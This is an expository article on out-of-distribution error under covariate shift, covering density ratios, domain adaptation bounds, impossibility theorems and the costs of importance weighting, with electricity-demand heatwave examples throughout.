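# Out-of-distribution error when a model is trained on common inputs and tested on rare ones

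## Training on common inputs, testing on rare ones

Out-of-distribution error is the error a predictive model makes on inputs that differ from those it learned from. People usually fit models where data are plentiful but often need predictions most where data are scarce. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) describes several engineering cases, such as scheduling a power plant's output for a heatwave hotter than any day in the plant's records, or approving a concrete mix on a long-term strength predicted from early-age tests. Textbook learning theory gives little guidance on either case, because it assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

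Much of the theory that does address the problem concerns a special case called covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs (covariates) changes but the rule that turns inputs into outputs stays the same. Amos Storkey gives an example in his chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. A model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from their recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban then changes how many people have each habit, but not the risk that goes with a given habit.

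The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of a paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He later explained that he had needed a title, and conceded that the name failed to indicate the context. Statisticians had long studied the problem as a form of selection bias, for instance in surveys whose respondents differ from the population. Shimodaira's remedy was to weight each observation by how common its input is in the population relative to the sample. With enough data, this weighting is best if the model is too simple to express the true rule. If the model can express the true rule, equal weights are best.

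### A model of electricity demand

A utility might predict a region's electricity demand from the day's temperature. Demand is high on cold days, lower on mild ones, and rises again on hot ones as air conditioners come on. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) fits a two-piece parabola to this relationship in hourly data from the Texas grid. We can rescale temperature so that the training days fill the interval [−1, 1], from the coldest day on record to the hottest. The utility has to plan for hotter days, in the range (1, 1.5]. If the record runs from 0 °C to 36 °C, 1.5 stands for 45 °C.

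Such days are rare, but a grid planner's job is largely to prepare for them. *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series* (2025) gives a typical reliability target of about 0.1/365, or 0.027%, for the probability that demand exceeds available capacity. This is equivalent to one shortfall every ten years.

The training temperatures come from the source distribution P, with density p. The temperatures on which the utility will judge the model come from the target distribution Q, with density q. Write f\* for the true rule, meaning the average demand at each temperature, and f̂ for the fitted model. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, measure the model's error on the target as

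∫ (f̂(x) − f\*(x))² q(x) dx.

Demand varies even between days of equal temperature, and a model whose only input is temperature can't predict that variation. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) splits the squared error on the target into an irreducible noise term, which covers such variation, and an excess term, which a better model could remove. The excess term is an integral weighted by q, the density of the target inputs. Ordinary training aims to make the same integral small with p, the density of the training inputs, in place of q, so a mistake of any size adds nothing to the integral where p is zero.

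Connecting demand at 0.9 with demand at 1.2 still requires an assumption about the rule, such as that it is a straight line, smooth, or a sum of simple parts. The set of rules the assumption allows is called a function class. In the closing discussion of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shai Ben-David calls the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" without such a restriction, and impossibility proofs make his point precise.

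A learner's function class is the set of rules it can learn, and a model is well-specified if that set contains the true rule. Suppose demand follows x² exactly, in suitable units, and the training days are spread evenly over [−1, 1]. A learner restricted to straight lines settles on a flat line at 1/3. Its typical error on the training days is about 0.3, which might look tolerable, but at 1.5 its error is 1.9. A learner that can fit parabolas recovers the rule from the same data and gets the hot days right. However, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, note that very complex models have a huge variance. The model therefore needs the right complexity, but the usual way to choose it, cross-validation on the training data, is biased when the inputs shift.

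### When the rule changes as well

Covariate shift excludes changes in f\* itself, which researchers call concept shift or conditional shift, but the two can easily occur together, as they do in electricity demand. The International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *How can energy efficiency alleviate rising heatwave-driven electricity demand?* reports that each extra degree in India added around 4 gigawatts (GW) to peak demand in 2019 and over 7 GW in 2024, because households had bought so many air conditioners in between. On a day 4 °C hotter than usual, a model with the 2019 slope would add about 16 GW for the heat, while the true increase in 2024 would be at least 28 GW. That error comes from the change in slope, not from the rarity of the temperature. IEA's *Staying cool without overheating the energy system* (2025) estimates that the slope could reach 12 GW per degree by 2030 without further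 action on efficiency.

The rule can also change while the inputs stay familiar. One dataset in Lawal and colleagues comes from a low-cost air-quality sensor that kept running into its first winter. For each input variable, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range. But cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensor's signal related to the carbon monoxide in the air. A check for unusual inputs would have found little, and reweighting the inputs cannot correct for a changed rule.

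### Three regimes of overlap

From here on, we assume the rule is the same for training and test days. What we can learn about hot days from the training record then depends on how P and Q differ. The basic measure of this difference is the density ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). A ratio of 20 at some temperature means that temperature is 20 times as common among test days as among training days.

The support of a distribution is the region in which it can produce data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define it formally as the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. Overlap means that any region with positive probability under the test distribution Q also has positive probability under the training distribution P. In probability theory this is called absolute continuity of Q with respect to P, and a closely related condition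 in causal inference is called positivity. A tail region is a part of the input space with little or no probability under P. Extrapolation is prediction outside the support of the training data.

The theory falls into three regimes, and small changes to the demand example produce each of them.

The mildest case is a bounded density ratio. Suppose the utility's record did include hot days, making up 2% of the total and spread evenly over (1, 1.5]. That is about 73 days in ten years. If the test days are also spread evenly over that range, the ratio is 50 throughout it. Ma and colleagues call a pair of distributions B-bounded if w(x) never exceeds B, so here B = 50, and B = 1 would mean no shift. Every kind of hot day is at least one-fiftieth as frequent in training as at test time. A long enough record will therefore contain any desired number of such days, though collecting it may take a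 very long time.

In the next regime the supports overlap but the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose hot days are still 2% of the training data but become steadily rarer towards 1.5, where their density reaches zero. The ratio is then 25 just above 1, 125 at 1.4 and 1,250 at 1.49. A fifth of the test days lie above 1.4, where ten years of training data contain about three days. For this regime Ma and colleagues use a weaker condition, that the average of w² under P is finite. The condition uses w² because weighting an example by w(x) also multiplies its noise by w(x), so the variance of the weighted average depends on the squared weights.

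Whether that condition holds depends on how the data thin out. If the density of hot days falls to zero in proportion to the distance from 1.5, the average of w² is infinite. If it falls in proportion to the square root of that distance, the average is about 67, not much worse than the 50 for the evenly spread record. It would be hard to tell by eye which of these two ways a record thins out.

*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) calls unbounded ratios quite common, and even two normal distributions can produce one. If the test distribution is the training distribution shifted up by one standard deviation, the ratio is about 12 at three standard deviations above the training mean and 90 at five, and it grows without limit beyond that. Much of the existing work assumes either that the ratio is bounded or that the analyst knows it exactly, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and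 Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) observes, but a utility doesn't know the ratio for the hottest days it will face, or whether it is bounded.

Finally, the supports may be disjoint. This is the demand example in its original form, with training temperatures in [−1, 1] and test temperatures in (1, 1.5]. (The two supports touch at the single temperature 1, which has probability zero.) The ratio is infinite on every test day and zero on every training day, so a method that weights the training data by w(x) gives every training day zero weight. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) simulates this situation in five dimensions with a nonparametric method, which assumes little about the shape of the rule. In the simulation, the source sample provided no useful information at a test point outside the source support.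 Any guarantee in this regime has to come from assumptions about the function class.

Disjoint supports also undermine the assumption that the rule stays the same. Chen and Xia show that source data determine the conditional distribution of the output only on the source's support, and that the distribution is arbitrary elsewhere. The utility may well believe that demand at 45 °C continues the curve it has measured up to 36 °C, but that belief is about how people and air conditioners behave in such heat, and no amount of data from P can test it.

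### What an average score hides

A model can do very badly in the tail and still have an excellent overall score. Count a forecast as an error if it misses by more than some tolerance, and suppose that 0.5% of all days lie in the tail. A model errs on 80% of those days and on 1% of the rest. Its overall error is

0.005 × 80% + 0.995 × 1% ≈ 1.4%.

Suppose a competing model has a 1.5% error rate regardless of the weather. Ranking the two by average error would favor the first model, even though it fails on four out of five hot days.

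Tail errors are part of all errors, so the tail error rate can be no larger than the overall error rate divided by the tail's share of cases. Here that bound is 1.395% / 0.005, or about 279%, which is too loose to be useful because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. To guarantee a tail error rate below 10% this way, the utility would need an overall error rate below 0.05%, about 28 times lower than its current rate.

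This case also falls in the bounded regime. If the target contains only the tail days, in the same relative proportions as in training, then w(x) = 1/0.005 = 200 on each of them, and the bound is 200 times the average error. With B = 200 and an ordinary model, that bound can be too large to be informative.

Real models show the same pattern, though less strongly. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) grouped historical data by temperature and computed a model's calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, within each group. The error rose from 0.000821 at the lowest temperatures to 0.0288 at the highest, a factor of 35. Lawal and colleagues measured interval coverage, the share of true outputs that fall inside a method's prediction intervals. When they made high values of one variable more common at test time while staying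 within the training range, the subgroup with the lowest coverage was 0.05 to 0.10 below the mean.

People should score the tail separately where tail data exist, but a test set may contain few tail cases. If 0.5% of cases are in the tail, a test set of 10,000 contains only about 50 tail cases and a test set of 200 contains about one, while there are none when the supports are disjoint.

### Theorems, experiments and field records

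A theorem can apply to inputs that nobody has observed. It covers every problem that meets its assumptions, including the worst one, so it can establish what a method guarantees and what no method could guarantee. However, the assumptions may be impossible to check where they matter. A result for smooth rules helps the utility only if demand is smooth above 1, and it may be too pessimistic if demand there is simpler than the worst case.

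To study error on inputs that have no recorded outcomes, experimenters hold back some of the outcomes they do have and test the model on those. Lawal and colleagues took 9,568 hourly records from a power plant, trained models on the coolest 75% of hours and tested them on the hottest 25%. They knew exactly how the inputs differed because they chose the split, and they could measure the error because the plant had also recorded its output in the hot hours. The results apply to those methods on that plant. The test hours also come from the plant's existing records, so applying the results to a heatwave hotter than any on record requires further extrapolation.

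Records of deployed systems include real accidents and failed forecasts, but they contain few extreme events, and nobody controls what else changed. The IEA's *India's electricity demand grows at night* reports that India's peak demand reached 270 GW on 21 May 2026, during a heatwave of up to 48 °C, compared with around 180 GW in 2019. A 2019 model that missed the new peak might have extrapolated badly to higher temperatures, or it might have had the right relationship between temperature and demand for a country with fewer air conditioners.

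Sometimes the causes can be separated. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on predicting ecosystem fluxes, reweights the data so that training and test errors refer to the same mix of inputs. If the rule has not changed, the two errors should then be similar, so a large remaining gap suggests that it has. But the reweighting uses the density ratio, so the comparison only works for inputs found in both the training and test data, which excludes the days hotter than any on record.

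## Proofs that no guarantee is possible without further assumptions

Suppose a function class contains two rules, f₀ and f₁, that agree everywhere the training distribution P can produce data but differ on some region D where the test distribution Q has positive probability. One of them is the true rule. A learner, meaning any procedure that turns data into predictions, gets any number of training examples, and perhaps some unlabeled test inputs, and then has to predict on D.

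Both rules give the same output at every training input, and we assume that any noise behaves the same way under both, so the data look the same under either rule. The learner's answer f̂ therefore cannot depend on which rule is true.

In classification with two labels, f₀ and f₁ give opposite labels at every point of D, so f̂ is wrong at each point under exactly one of them. Any learner's error rate on D, averaged over the two rules, is therefore one half. With three or more labels, f̂ can be wrong under both rules at the same point, so the average is at least one half.

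In regression, let g be the gap between f₀(x) and f₁(x), and m the point midway between them. Any prediction a satisfies

½(a − f₀(x))² + ½(a − f₁(x))² = (a − m)² + g²/4.

The best choice is a = m, which still leaves a quarter of the squared gap. Integrating over D, weighted by q, gives a lower bound on the target error averaged over the two rules. At least one of the two errors is as large as the average, so every learner has at least this much target error on some rule in the class. The bound does not depend on the number of training examples.

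In the demand example, suppose the test days are spread evenly over (1, 1.5] and demand follows x² throughout the record. Above 1, demand might keep following x², or it might level off at 1 because every air conditioner is running at full power. At 1.5, demand would be 2.25 under the first rule and 1 under the second, measured in units of the difference in demand between the mildest and hottest days on record. The squared gap between the two curves averages about 0.47 over the hot days, and a quarter of that is 0.12. Whatever the utility forecasts, its root-mean-square error is therefore at least 0.34 under one of the two rules. A forecast midway between the curves has an error of 0.34 under either rule. A forecast of x² has no error if demand keeps following x², and an error of 0.69 if demand levels off.

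Demand could also climb faster than the parabola, say as x² + c(x − 1) above 1. If the class allows every value of c, the worst-case error has no upper limit. But if the class contains only parabolas, the argument doesn't apply, because two parabolas that agree at three points are the same parabola.

### The divergence bound

The best-known general guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two labels, drawn from a class H. Every classifier h in H satisfies

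target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d(P, Q) + λ.

The source error is the error rate on inputs from P, which can be estimated from the training data. The divergence d depends on how often pairs of classifiers in H disagree. Half of d is the largest difference, over all such pairs, between the probability of disagreement under P and under Q, so it lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H works well on both distributions. The bound does not assume covariate shift, and a change in the labeling rule between P and Q can increase λ.

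Let h\* be the classifier that achieves λ. On test inputs, h can err only where h\* errs or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on test inputs than on training inputs. On training inputs, they disagree only where at least one of them errs. Combining these three facts proves the bound.

Much of the bound's appeal is that estimating d takes no test labels. One trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues note that d is intractable to compute exactly for most reasonable classes, so in practice people approximate it. Estimating λ does take test labels, which the utility lacks. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, find the same structure in later bounds: a source error, a divergence, and a term that one usually cannot quantify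 without some target labels.

The bound is vacuous when the classifiers in H can tell the two regions apart. Suppose the utility wants to flag days on which demand will exceed capacity, and H contains every rule of the form "yes above temperature t". The rules with t = 1 and t = 1.5 disagree on exactly the hot days, which have probability 0 under P and 1 under Q. So ½d is 1, and the upper bound on the error rate is at least 100%. Threshold rules are about the simplest class there is, and adding more classifiers to H cannot lower the divergence.

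Overlap barely lowers ½d. In the earlier example of a record with 2% hot days, spread evenly, ½d is still 0.98, however long the record gets. Yet the density ratio there never exceeds 50, so the target error is at most 50 times the source error, and a learner that drives the source error to zero also drives the error on hot days to zero.

An empty bound also doesn't prove that the learner will fail. If demand exceeds capacity above 0.5, the record has days on both sides of that temperature, and a learner that places the cut-off near 0.5 gets every hot day right. If demand has never exceeded capacity, the true cut-off could be 1 or 1.5, and the two-rule argument applies. The divergence is the same in both cases. Feng and Tian (2024) make a similar criticism in *Lecture 2*, and add that the divergence is symmetric, although swapping the training and test distributions changes the learning problem.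 In one of their examples, training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 2], test inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], and the true cut-off is ½. Half the divergence is ½, although the target error is at most twice the source error.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that even a learner that studies the unlabelled test inputs before choosing a classifier needs both a small divergence between the two input distributions and a small λ to guarantee low test error. Covariate shift combined with only one of these conditions is not enough.

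Redko and colleagues state both theorems in the same form. However small λ (in the first theorem) or the divergence (in the second) must be, there are distributions P and Q on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule meets the assumptions but, with probability at least one half, gives the learner a target error of at least one half, which is no better than random guessing.

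The capacity example illustrates the first theorem. Whether the true cut-off is 1 or 1.5, H contains a rule that is perfect on both training and test days, so λ is zero, but the learner still can't tell which cut-off is the true one.

The proof of the second theorem uses interleaved training and test points. For example, training days might fall only on the odd-numbered of 200 evenly spaced temperatures, and test days only on the even-numbered ones. Demand is below capacity on every training day. On the test days it is either always below capacity or always above. In either case a single rule covers all 200 temperatures, so covariate shift holds. Two cut-off rules disagree on an interval, and any interval holds almost equal numbers of odd and even temperatures, so ½d is 0.01. But if demand is above capacity on the test days, a cut-off that is right on every training day is wrong at 99 or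 all 100 of the test temperatures, and λ is 0.99. The training data are identical in the two cases, so no learner can do better than chance in both.

The theorems imply that a general guarantee can't drop either condition, small divergence or small λ, without replacing it with another assumption. Learning can still succeed in particular cases where the divergence or λ is large, as the cut-off at 0.5 shows.

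### How much data, and what unlabelled inputs can buy

One candidate is overlap. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that even strong overlap can leave the learner needing an enormous sample. In their setting the density ratio never exceeds 2, the divergence is zero, and the learner knows that one of two classifiers, "always yes" or "always no", is perfect on the test inputs. A single labelled test example would settle which. Without one, to get an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs a total of at least

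√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N)

examples, labelled and unlabelled together, where N is the number of possible inputs.

The square root comes from a version of the birthday problem. Suppose half of the N inputs are labeled "yes" and half "no", with no pattern, and training inputs are drawn evenly from all of them. Test inputs come from only one half. To find out which half, the learner needs some input to appear in both samples, which becomes likely only once the samples contain roughly √N inputs.

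With ε and δ both at 0.1, the minimum is about 775 examples for a million possible inputs and about 9 × 10¹⁴ for 100 yes-or-no features. Limiting how fast the label can change between nearby inputs helps, but only when there are few features. The theorem then has (L + 1)ᵈ in place of N, where L is the limit on the rate of change and d is now the number of features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. For L = 9, the minimum is 3 examples with one feature, about 77,000 with ten and nearly 8 billion with twenty. This minimum would hardly matter to a utility that uses only temperature, but it might matter to one that adds humidity, wind, hour and a dozen other variables.

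Most of these examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones. One of Ben-David and Urner's methods divides the input space into small boxes, discards every training example whose box contains no test input, and fits a classifier to the rest. The number of labelled examples required depends on the complexity of the class and the degree of overlap, much as in ordinary learning, while the number of unlabelled ones grows with the number of boxes.

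Unlabelled test inputs are sometimes necessary. Suppose a planner must flag high-demand days with a single temperature cut-off, either "yes above t" or "yes below t". The record is one-third cold days, one-third mild and one-third hot, and demand is high on the cold and hot days. No single cut-off gets all three right. If the test days are mild and hot, the planner needs "yes above t"; if they are mild and cold, the planner needs "yes below t". A planner who picks the wrong rule misclassifies at least half of the test days. The planner cannot tell from any amount of past demand data which case applies, but can tell from a list of test temperatures. Redko and colleagues report a theorem of this kind for learners that must choose a predictor from a fixed class.

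In other cases, knowing the test inputs adds nothing. Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that labelled training data are enough if a class of limited complexity contains a perfect rule for the training distribution and the density ratio is bounded. Where there are no training data, test inputs can't replace the missing outputs. For example, the utility could know the temperature of every future hot day and still not know whether demand levels off.

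### An unchanged rule outside the training range

All of these negative results hold even when the rule stays the same. That it does can't be confirmed from training data, even where P and Q overlap. In an example from Redko and colleagues, with numbers filled in, the training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], the label is "yes" except between 0.7 and 0.9, and each classifier predicts "yes" only below a threshold t. The best fit is t = 0.7, which errs only on the top tenth of the range. If the test inputs all lie in that tenth and the rule is unchanged, this classifier is always wrong, while reweighting the training data towards the test inputs gives t = 1, which is always right. If the label there has changed to "no", t = 0.7 is always right and t = 1 is always wrong. The training data and test inputs are the same in both cases.

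Outside the support of P the difficulty is more basic, since the training distribution leaves the rule arbitrary there, as noted earlier. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, trace this to the definition of conditional probability. A function Pr(A | X = x) counts as the conditional probability of an event A if, for every region B,

Pr(A and X in B) = ∫ over B of Pr(A | X = x) p(x) dx.

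If P assigns B zero probability, both sides are zero whatever values the function takes on B. So any conditional distribution of demand at 45 °C satisfies the definition.

When the training and test supports are disjoint, covariate shift therefore places no restriction on how the rules in the two regions are related. Any rule on the training region can be joined with any rule on the test region to form one function. That function is the same for P and Q, so covariate shift holds. Even demand readings from the hot days could not refute the assumption. A utility that says "the rule has not changed" usually means something stronger, such as that the same formula continues to hold, which is an assumption about the function class.

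The gap also affects error bounds that measure how much the rule has changed by averaging the difference between the training rule and the test rule over test inputs. Outside the support, that average can take any value. In the 2026 version of their work, Chen and Xia instead match test inputs to training inputs by optimal transport, which roughly means moving one distribution onto the other with the least total movement, and compare the outputs within each pair. This comparison is well defined even for disjoint supports, and it leads to an error bound if the model and the loss function don't change too fast.

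However, this measure can be above zero even when the formula doesn't change. If demand is x² on every day, the measure is 1.25 in the demand example, because demand on the hot days is on average 1.25 units higher than on the training days they are matched with. Estimating it also requires some outputs from the test distribution, so the utility can't use it to predict what will happen at 45 °C.

### The reply that worst cases are unnatural

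It is fair to object that the interleaved temperatures are unrealistic, since demand doesn't flip between odd and even tenths of a degree, and real inputs with similar features tend to have similar outputs. That objection is weaker against the parabola and the plateau, because an engineer could defend either.

The objection holds only if it specifies which functions count as natural. Requiring smoothness is not enough, because the function that equals x² up to 1 and x² + c·exp(−1/(x − 1)) above 1 is infinitely differentiable and matches the parabola on every training day, yet exceeds it by 0.135c at 1.5. With c = 10 that is 1.35, more than the gap between the parabola and the plateau. To exclude such functions, one has to set a numerical limit on how fast demand or its slope can change, or assume a fixed form such as a line or a parabola. One can then check whether any two functions in the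 chosen class agree on the training region but differ on the test region, and by how much. The training data can't show that the class is right beyond their range.

Using probabilities instead of the worst case gives the same result. Suppose the utility assigns the parabola and the plateau prior odds of 3 to 1. Each training day's data are equally likely under both, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 3 to 1, even after a century of days no hotter than 36 °C.

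## Guarantees from density ratios, and what reweighting costs

When the training distribution P covers everything the test distribution Q can produce, one can rewrite an average over test inputs as an average over training inputs. Let L(x) be a model's average loss at input x, such as its squared error or its probability of misclassifying x. Then

target error = ∫ L(x) q(x) dx = ∫ L(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · p(x) dx = ∫ w(x) L(x) p(x) dx.

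The middle step, called a change of measure, multiplies and divides by p(x), so p(x) has to be positive wherever q(x) is. L(x) must also be the same for training and test inputs. This holds under covariate shift, because L(x) depends only on the model's prediction at x and the distribution of the output given x, and neither changes.

If w never exceeds B, replacing w(x) by B in the last integral gives

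target error ≤ B × source error.

A learner who wants a target error of ε can therefore aim for a source error of ε/B. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018) conclude in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* that any class of rules that is efficiently learnable without a shift is also efficiently learnable with one, from a sample whose size grows polynomially with B.

This inequality does not contradict Ben-David and Urner's theorem, because it also holds in their example, though it is uninformative there. Each of the learner's two classifiers is wrong on half of the training inputs, so the bound on the target error is 2 × ½ = 100%. Pagnoni and colleagues add that learning to predict the patternless labels in that proof would require a huge sample even without a shift.

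### Ignoring events that are rare at test time

A bound on w has to hold at every input, including inputs that hardly ever occur at test time. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a weaker condition from earlier work on domain adaptation, which considers only events of probability at least ε under Q. The weight ratio is

ρ(ε) = the smallest value of P(E)/Q(E) over all events E with Q(E) ≥ ε.

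It lies between 0 and 1, and it is at least 1/B if w never exceeds B.

The sample size also depends on how flexible the function class is, which the VC dimension measures. A class of yes-or-no classifiers shatters a set of k points if, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to label them, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For rules of the form "yes above temperature t", d is 1. These rules can give a single day either label, but they can't label the cooler of two days "yes" and the hotter one "no". Adding rules of the form "yes below t" raises d to 2.

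Suppose the class contains the true rule and the labels have no noise. Aaronson and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class that fits the whole training set has a target error of at most ε, provided the sample size is at least

C · d/(ερ) · log(1/(δερ)),

where ρ means ρ(ε) and C is a constant. The proof is short. If a classifier errs on at least ε of the test inputs, its errors form an event with probability at least ε under Q, and therefore at least ερ under P. The classical theorem for learning without a shift gives the sample size that rules out every classifier with a source error above a chosen level. Setting that level to ερ gives the result.

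In the record where 2% of days are hot and spread evenly over (1, 1.5], ρ is 0.02 for every ε, so d/(ερ) is 500d for a target error of 10%. If the hot days instead thin out steadily to zero at 1.5, the worst event is the hottest tenth of the test days. Then ρ(ε) = 0.02ε, and d/(ερ) rises to 5,000d. The required record length grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, but it is still finite, even though w has no upper limit and the average of w² is infinite.

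The training record can even have a gap. If the 2% of hot days were spread evenly over (1, 1.45], the ratio would be infinite for a tenth of the test days, but ρ(0.2) would be about 0.011. A target error of 20% would still be achievable, because misclassifying every day above 1.45 would account for only half of it. Aaronson and colleagues concede that their theorem excludes most cases of practical interest, where ρ may be zero because the test distribution includes points that never occur in training.

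### Weighting the training data

Both results concern a learner that treats all its training examples equally. With importance weighting, the analyst instead multiplies each example's loss by w(x) and picks the model with the smallest average weighted loss. A day with w = 50 then counts as much as 50 days with w = 1. By the change of measure, any fixed model's expected weighted loss is exactly its target error.

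The cost is variance, since a few heavily weighted examples can decide the result. Write E[w²] for the average of w² under P. The average of w is 1, so its variance is E[w²] − 1. The usual summary of the cost is the effective sample size,

n / E[w²],

which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. In the evenly spread record, E[w²] is 50, so ten years of data, or 3,650 days, have an effective sample size of 73. That is exactly the number of hot days, because the ordinary days get no weight.

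Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turned this into error bounds, assuming that the analyst knows w exactly. (They write P for the test distribution and Q for the training distribution, the reverse of the usage here.) For a single model with losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ weighted training error + 2B·log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2·E[w²]·log(1/δ)/n).

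The last term usually dominates, and it depends on n only through the effective sample size, n/E[w²]. With ten years of data and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to about 31 percentage points for the hot days, compared with about 4 if there were no shift. Choosing among many models adds the logarithm of their number to log(1/δ).

A better proof could not remove the dependence on E[w²]. Under mild conditions, Cortes and colleagues show that, with some fixed positive probability, the weighted error of at least one model in the class is off by at least √((E[w²] − 1)/(4n)). They also prove a bound for unbounded weights, as long as E[w²] is finite. In its simple form, that bound shrinks like n^(−3/8), somewhat slower than the usual n^(−1/2).

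### Two normal distributions

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), calls the assumption of bounded weights "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless". His example is two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 0.05, which are almost indistinguishable but have an unbounded density ratio. The very large weights occur only at inputs that are extremely improbable under both distributions, so E[w²] is still finite.

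In general, let the source be N(0, 1) and the target N(μ, 1). Dividing one density by the other gives w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2), so

E[w²] = exp(−μ²) · E[exp(2μx)] = exp(−μ²) · exp(2μ²) = exp(μ²).

Shalizi's shift of 0.05 reduces the effective sample size by a quarter of one percent. A shift of one standard deviation requires about 2.7 source examples for each effective example, a shift of two requires 55, and a shift of three requires 8,100. For independent features, the second moments multiply, so ten features that each shift by one standard deviation require exp(10), or about 22,000, source examples for each effective example.

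Analysts usually estimate the effective sample size from the weights in their sample, as (Σw)²/Σw². This estimate can be far too high. When μ = 3, most of E[w²] comes from inputs near 6, and a standard normal variable exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no such input, so the formula typically gives a few dozen, while n/E[w²] is 1.2. A high estimate is therefore weak evidence that the effective sample size is large, though a low one is still a good reason for concern.

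If the two distributions also differ in width, E[w²] is finite only when the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested both sides of this limit in a two-dimensional classification problem. When the source clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target clusters, the error with importance weighting fell fairly quickly as training points were added, but when they were 0.3 times as wide, it was still close to 50% after 5,000 points.

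Capping the largest weights reduces the variance but introduces some bias. In the same classification problem at 0.75, capping made no difference until it reached the top 1% of weights, and then it made performance worse. Grouping the weights by size and replacing each with its group's average worked better, and the model learned faster than with the exact weights.

As another compromise, Shimodaira's original paper suggested raising the weights to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). In the normal example, a power of ½ amounts to targeting N(μ/2, 1). For μ = 3, this reduces the number of source examples needed per effective example from 8,100 to about 9.5, but the fit is tuned to inputs only halfway to the target. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), analysts commonly choose the power with an information criterion or weighted cross-validation,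 and the final prediction then doesn't account for the uncertainty in that choice.

### When equal weights are better

Shimodaira's large-sample result in favour of equal weights, for a model that can express the true rule, compared them only with other ways of weighting. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that no method of any kind does better by more than a constant factor, once the sample is large enough. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters under which the observed outputs are most probable. Its excess error on the target is of order

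Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n.

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target. The inverse of I_S describes how imprecisely the source data determine the parameters, and I_T describes how much parameter errors matter on the target. Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. The density ratio doesn't appear, and it can be unbounded.

For a straight line through the origin, y = βx + noise, with the same two normal distributions, the unweighted fit's estimated slope has variance of about 1/n, in units of the noise variance. A slope error of that size causes a squared prediction error of x²/n at input x, which averages (μ² + 1)/n on the target. The weighted fit estimates the same slope, but Shimodaira's large-sample formula gives it an average squared prediction error on the target of exp(μ²)·(1 + 4μ²)/(1 + μ²), divided by n.

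| Shift μ | Source examples per effective one | n × squared error, equal weights | n × squared error, importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 55 | 5 | 186 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 10 | 30,000 |

At a shift of three standard deviations, the weighted fit needs about 3,000 times as much data as the unweighted fit to reach the same accuracy. Weighting discards most of the information that points far from the target carry about the slope.

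Ma and colleagues found something similar for kernel ridge regression, which fits a curve from a large class by minimising the squared error plus λ times a measure of the curve's roughness. If the true rule is in the class and the density ratio is at most B, the unweighted fit achieves the best possible worst-case rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The analyst needs to know only B, not the ratio itself. For one standard kind of kernel and a sample of size n, the error shrinks like (B/n)^(2/3), as if the sample were B times smaller.

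Achieving this rate requires less smoothing than usual. For that kernel, λ should shrink in proportion to B^(−1/3), so for the record with B = 50 it should be between a quarter and a third of its normal value. Fitting the data as closely as possible under a fixed limit on roughness, set at the roughness of the true rule, works as well as the penalty when there is no shift but can do much worse when there is one. Ma and colleagues construct problems in which B grows like n^(2/3) and the error of this constrained fit never falls below a positive constant, while the error of the penalised fit shrinks to zero like n^(−2/9). The constrained fit can fail because the best curve on training inputs can be far from the best on test inputs. In their simulations, the penalised fit compensates for this by becoming rougher as B increases.

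When the ratio is unbounded but E[w²] is at most V², their guarantee does use weights, capped at √(nV²). For the record that thins out like a square root, V² is about 67, so with ten years of data the cap is about 495 and affects only the hottest 0.5% of the test days.

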